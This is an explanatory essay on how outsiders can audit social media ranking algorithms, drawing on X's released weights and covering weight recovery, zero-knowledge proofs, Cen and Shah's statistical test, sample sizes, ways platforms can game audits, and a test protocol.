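In 2023 Twitter withheld the training data and the trained model, citing users' safety and privacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the company had already updated the file of ranking weights once since the release.

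X left the ranking weights out of its January 2026 algorithm release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that outsiders could not reproduce X's recommendations without the trained model. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the release showed the basic design but did not let anyone check whether X favored certain political content. The small model released in May did not fill this gap. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale calls it a two-layer toy, useful for running the whole process on a sample of sports posts.

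The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting users who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of any labels it had applied to their account or posts. But even complete code would not prove that X's servers run it. In July Elon Musk had promised that outside reviewers would check this, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later X had not named the auditors or explained how they would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). No results appear to have been published since.

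A matching check would have to cover settings as well as code. According to Mick, the December version contains a score for whether people finish a video, which has a weight of zero, and a switched-off rule that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70 percent. X could activate either by changing one setting.

### Comparing two sets of weights

When the weights are public, an inspector should compare their ratios, because doubling every weight in a sum leaves the order of posts unchanged. Li and Gao prove that two weighted sums with positive weights always produce the same order only if their weights have the same ratios.

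Between August and December, X raised its penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 points to 55.72, but it also raised the points for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Relative to likes, the penalty therefore fell, from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. A follow was worth 4 points on both dates, so the penalty rose from the equivalent of 10.8 follows to 13.9. Reporting only that the penalty increased would miss that "not interested" came to count for less relative to likes.

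Outsiders can also rebuild the system from published code and simulate a change, as Li and Gao did with the 2023 version of X's. They had to fill many gaps. Their model used 18 facts about each user and post, compared with several thousand in X's. They trained it themselves on public posts, and they chose a weight of 2 for quotes because the published list of weights didn't include one. Their data did not show who had seen each post, so they estimated exposure from the scores.

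They then compared the simulation with the view counts of 18,884 real posts. Posts linking to low-credibility sites received similar shares of the simulated exposure (22.1 percent) and the real views (20.6 percent). But the most-seen tenth of posts received 82.5 percent of the simulated exposure and 98.1 percent of the real views, so the simulation understates how far a few posts spread. It can give a good idea of which way a new scoring rule would shift exposure, but not of which rule X was using on a given day, because different rules could produce similar totals.

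### Recovering the weights from logs

An inspector with access to a platform's logs can do better, provided that the logs contain the predictions and the final score for each post. Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies. One post has a 10 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a reply and a score of 0.15. Another has a 20 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and the same score:

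0.10 × like weight + 0.02 × reply weight = 0.15

0.20 × like weight + 0.01 × reply weight = 0.15

The only weights that fit these scores are 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If two posts with the same predictions as the original pair score 0.17 and 0.16 a month later, the reply weight has risen to 6. If the predictions have changed but the weights still come out as 0.5 and 5, the platform has retrained its models without changing this part of its objective.

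By Mick's count, X has 31 scores, so in principle 31 sufficiently different posts would be enough to recover all the weights. An inspector would have to trust the logs, though, and would need many more posts to find rules that apply only to certain posts, such as one that removes reply points from posts written to get replies.

### Cryptographic proofs

Audrey Tang, who was invited to assist with X's publication of its recommender, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that publishing the running weights would not establish which system the company had released. One remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published code gets the same program and therefore the same hash. But someone still has to confirm that the program on the server has that hash and that it produced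 the feed.

A zero-knowledge proof can provide the second part of that confirmation. It allows one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a feed, the statement could be that a particular model, given this user's data and these posts, produced these scores. The platform first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties it to one model. Engineers translate the model and the scoring formula into a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the remaining steps in this form:

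proof = PROVE(proving key, public input, private data)

VERIFY(verification key, public input, proof) = accept or reject

The private data might be the user's history and, if the company wants to keep it secret, the model. The auditor can check the proof without seeing either.

Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than producing one, so the platform does most of the computing. If each proof took one minute and a platform served a billion feeds a day, proving all of them would require about 700,000 machines working around the clock. *ZKTorch* (2025) proposes reducing the computation for such proofs by combining many smaller ones in parallel.

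A platform could also prove only a random sample. If 1 percent of its feeds did not come from the committed model, a check of 300 random feeds would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The platform would have to commit to its records of all the feeds before learning which ones the auditor had picked. Otherwise it could correct only those.

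The method is not yet ready for routine use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a framework for audits of this kind and tests it on a financial risk model and on other models of increasing size. The paper lists trials with companies in real settings as future work.

A valid proof also covers only the calculation of scores. It would still be valid if the platform removed all videos about Tibet before ranking, entered a false viewing history, or had the app display the videos in a different order. An auditor can narrow these gaps by requiring the proof to cover the selection of candidates and the rules applied after scoring, and by comparing the result with what users' phones display. Proving that the platform used the committed model does not show that the model serves any public goal.

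### Cen and Shah's test

Outsiders can test a platform's algorithm without seeing its code. Cen and Shah (2020) designed such a test in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* for rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of users alike. For example, a rule might require that the platform's choice of articles with medical advice on COVID-19 not depend on whether a user leans left or right.

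The test represents the recommender as a function F. Given an input x, such as a user's history and the available posts, it produces a feed of m posts. Cen and Shah treat these posts as random draws from a distribution with unknown parameters θ(x), which could describe, for instance, the average stance of the articles and how much they vary. The rule covers a set of input pairs (x, x′), which are identical except for the characteristic that should not matter. For each pair, the auditor runs the recommender on both inputs and chooses between two hypotheses:

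H₀: θ(x) = θ(x′)

H₁: θ(x) ≠ θ(x′)

From each feed the auditor estimates the parameters, written θ̃ and θ̃′. The platform fails on that pair if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared difference between the two feeds, adjusted by the Fisher information I, which measures how precisely a post reveals the parameters. On the right, χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a standard statistical cutoff for r parameters, and ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a platform that treats both users alike.

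With one parameter, the average stance, and a known variance, the calculation is short. Suppose the auditor rates each article from −3 (strongly against vaccines) to 3 (strongly in favor), collects 200 articles for each user and sets ε at 5 percent. The cutoff is then 3.84 and the platform fails if

gap² ÷ variance ≥ 2 × 3.84 ÷ 200 = 0.038

If the two averages differ by 0.3 and the variance is 1, the left side is 0.09 and the platform fails. If they differ by 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the platform passes.

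Cen and Shah prove that the chance of a false accusation approaches ε or less as feeds get longer, under these assumptions:

- The auditor can run the recommender on any chosen input, including an invented user, and see the feed.
- The posts in a feed are independent draws from the same distribution.
- That distribution belongs to a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the bell curve.
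- The feeds are long.

The least realistic assumption is that each recommendation is independent of the others. Platforms deliberately space out similar posts, and they choose the next video partly from the user's reaction to the last one. Limited access is the other large obstacle, since outsiders using scripted accounts can only approximate the inputs.

Cen and Shah also make a more ambitious claim, which links the test to users' decisions. The test's estimator represents what they call the "most gullible user", someone whose beliefs depend entirely on the feed. If even this person would not end up with detectably different beliefs, they argue, the feeds should not lead other users to different decisions either. This argument lets an auditor reason about decisions without collecting personal data, but it relies on a simplified model of how people form beliefs and does not measure outcomes.

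A pass can also mean that the auditor collected too little data. With 2,000 articles per user instead of 200, the threshold falls to 0.0038, and the gap of 0.1 that passed before now fails. A regulation based on this test would therefore have to specify feed length as well as ε. It would also need to allow some failures when there are many pairs, because a compliant platform with a 5 percent chance of failing on each of 100 independent pairs would pass all of them less than 1 percent of the time. Cen and Shah let the auditor set a permitted share of failures. If the limit were ten in 100, the same platform would exceed it only about 1 percent of the time.

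Cen and Shah's analysis also shows that a platform can pass without treating the users more alike. If it adds articles from both extremes until the variance is 4, the gap of 0.3 gives 0.09 ÷ 4, or 0.0225, which is below the original threshold. Collecting 2,000 articles would expose the gap again. Cen and Shah see the added variety as an advantage, because it would show right-leaning users some left-leaning outlets and vice versa. But it could also consist of bad medical advice from both sides.

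An auditor could test whether a ranking objective has changed by running the old and new software for the same user with the same available posts. A difference in the results would show that the ranking had changed, but the auditor would still need the logs to distinguish new weights from new predictions. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes a related method that compares the platform's feed with a reference feed. This method suits a rule that sets a benchmark, such as a feed without personal data.

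### How many users or posts a test needs

Experiments on users need a sample large enough to detect the effect a rule is meant to have. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does (the power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve and are the source of the approximation used earlier for wellbeing surveys, 16 ÷ effect². More exactly, for two equal groups:

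users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 users per group, and detecting an effect of 0.03 requires about 17,400. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations on polarization. Detecting that reliably from a single survey would take about 21,500 people per group, more than twice the study's entire sample.

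Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces the required sample, because much of the variation in survey answers comes from lasting differences between people. Someone who was hostile to the other party in September probably still is in December, and researchers can subtract the part of the December answer that the September answer predicts. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by 49 percent, from 17,400 to about 8,900. Averaging four surveys after the change instead of using one lowers it further, to about 5,000, if the effect lasts and every pair of surveys is equally correlated.

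For exposure, the auditor compares shares of posts. To detect a rise in one kind of post from 10 to 12 percent of the feed, the calculation is

posts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

This is correct only if the posts are independent, for example if each comes from a different user. Otherwise the auditor needs the same correction for similar posts as in the TikTok audits. With 50 posts per user and a correlation of 0.1 between posts from the same user, the correction multiplies the requirement by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. Each group then needs about 22,600 posts from roughly 450 users. Collecting 200 posts from each user would reduce the number of users only to about 400.

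The similarity within each person therefore raises one figure and lowers the other. Extra posts from the same person add little new information when researchers compare different people's feeds, but the similarity removes noise when they compare people's answers with their own earlier answers.

A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect still misses one in five, so a platform should not count as compliant just because a test found no significant violation. Otherwise it could pass by running a study too small to detect one. A regulator could set a limit and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit is 12 percent and the estimate is 11 percent with an interval from 9.5 to 12.5, the platform would have to collect more data because the interval crosses the limit.

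### How a platform can game a test

A platform can recognize an auditor's accounts and treat them differently, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Scripted accounts are often easy to spot, and TikTok's bot detection eventually ended the audit of its feed during the 2024 election. A platform that can block such accounts could also show them a cleaner feed.

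The best protection against special treatment of test accounts is to test feeds the platform has already served to real users. The committed records described above allow this because the auditor chooses among them afterward, so there is no test account to recognize. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses cryptography to address companies' usual objection that an audit would expose their data and models. A simpler method is to compare feeds recorded by volunteers with those of scripted accounts that have similar viewing histories. If 12 percent of the volunteers' videos are about weight loss but only 5 percent of the scripted accounts' are, the auditor should suspect either that the platform is treating the scripted accounts differently or that the scripts don't resemble real behavior.

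A single test, however good, can't easily prevent a platform from complying only while it is being watched. Both the Cen and Shah test and the 2022 framework still work when the recommender's internal design changes, so an auditor can repeat them on dates the company doesn't know. If a platform complied in only half of all weeks, there would be about a 3 percent chance that five tests in randomly chosen weeks would all find it compliant. Frequent testing also catches changes not meant to deceive, which may include Meta's emergency measures during the 2020 election study.

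A company can also change how it labels content. Suppose people have judged 100 of 1,000 archived videos to be about self-harm. The old classifier finds 90 of these, and the new one finds 60. If neither labels any other videos by mistake, the reported share falls from 9 to 6 percent without any change in what users see. An auditor can detect this by keeping a secret set of videos labeled by people and running every new version of the classifier on it. The auditor needs to add to the set regularly, because users invent new words and images to get around filters.

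### A test protocol

Suppose a regulator wants a video app to protect teenagers from long runs of videos about sadness or body image. The company should choose its measure and baseline before seeing the results, because a company that chooses either afterward can nearly always find one that favors it.

1. Define the goal as a quantity. The regulator could use the rabbit-hole rate from the TikTok example, with the same limit of 20 percent of any 200 videos, and require the app to halve it from 1 percent of teenagers to 0.5 percent. The definition should include the labeling method and the margin of error.

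2. Fix the baseline. The company saves the old model, weights, settings and classifier, and publishes their hashes. It also records several months of feeds, so that the auditor knows how much the share varies anyway.

3. Randomize. The company assigns teenagers by chance to the old or the new ranking. Detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700 in each group. If the new version is likely to protect people, a staggered rollout is better than a long holdout.

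4. Measure exposure. The auditor uses what the phones displayed and not only the list that the server sent, and counts everyone assigned to each group, including those who used the app less or left. The logs show whether the company met the target by changing weights, predictions or later rules.

5. Measure outcomes. Surveys can ask about mood and sleep, but with 4,700 people per group and a single survey, the test would reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 standard deviations or more. If the regulator cares about smaller ones, it needs repeated surveys or a larger sample, and it should decide this before the test starts.

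6. Keep measuring after retraining. Most of the extra late-night use in the bedtime-reminder experiment came after the campaign had ended. A small holdout can continue if the new version has not proved safer. The company should record the date of every retraining and every other change to ranking.

7. Let an independent party hold the data. A university or a public statistical office could keep the assignment list, the feeds and the survey answers, and give approved researchers access under privacy rules. It should receive the data as the test runs, since nobody can record an old feed afterward. The company could check the report for errors and personal information but could not delay or block its publication.
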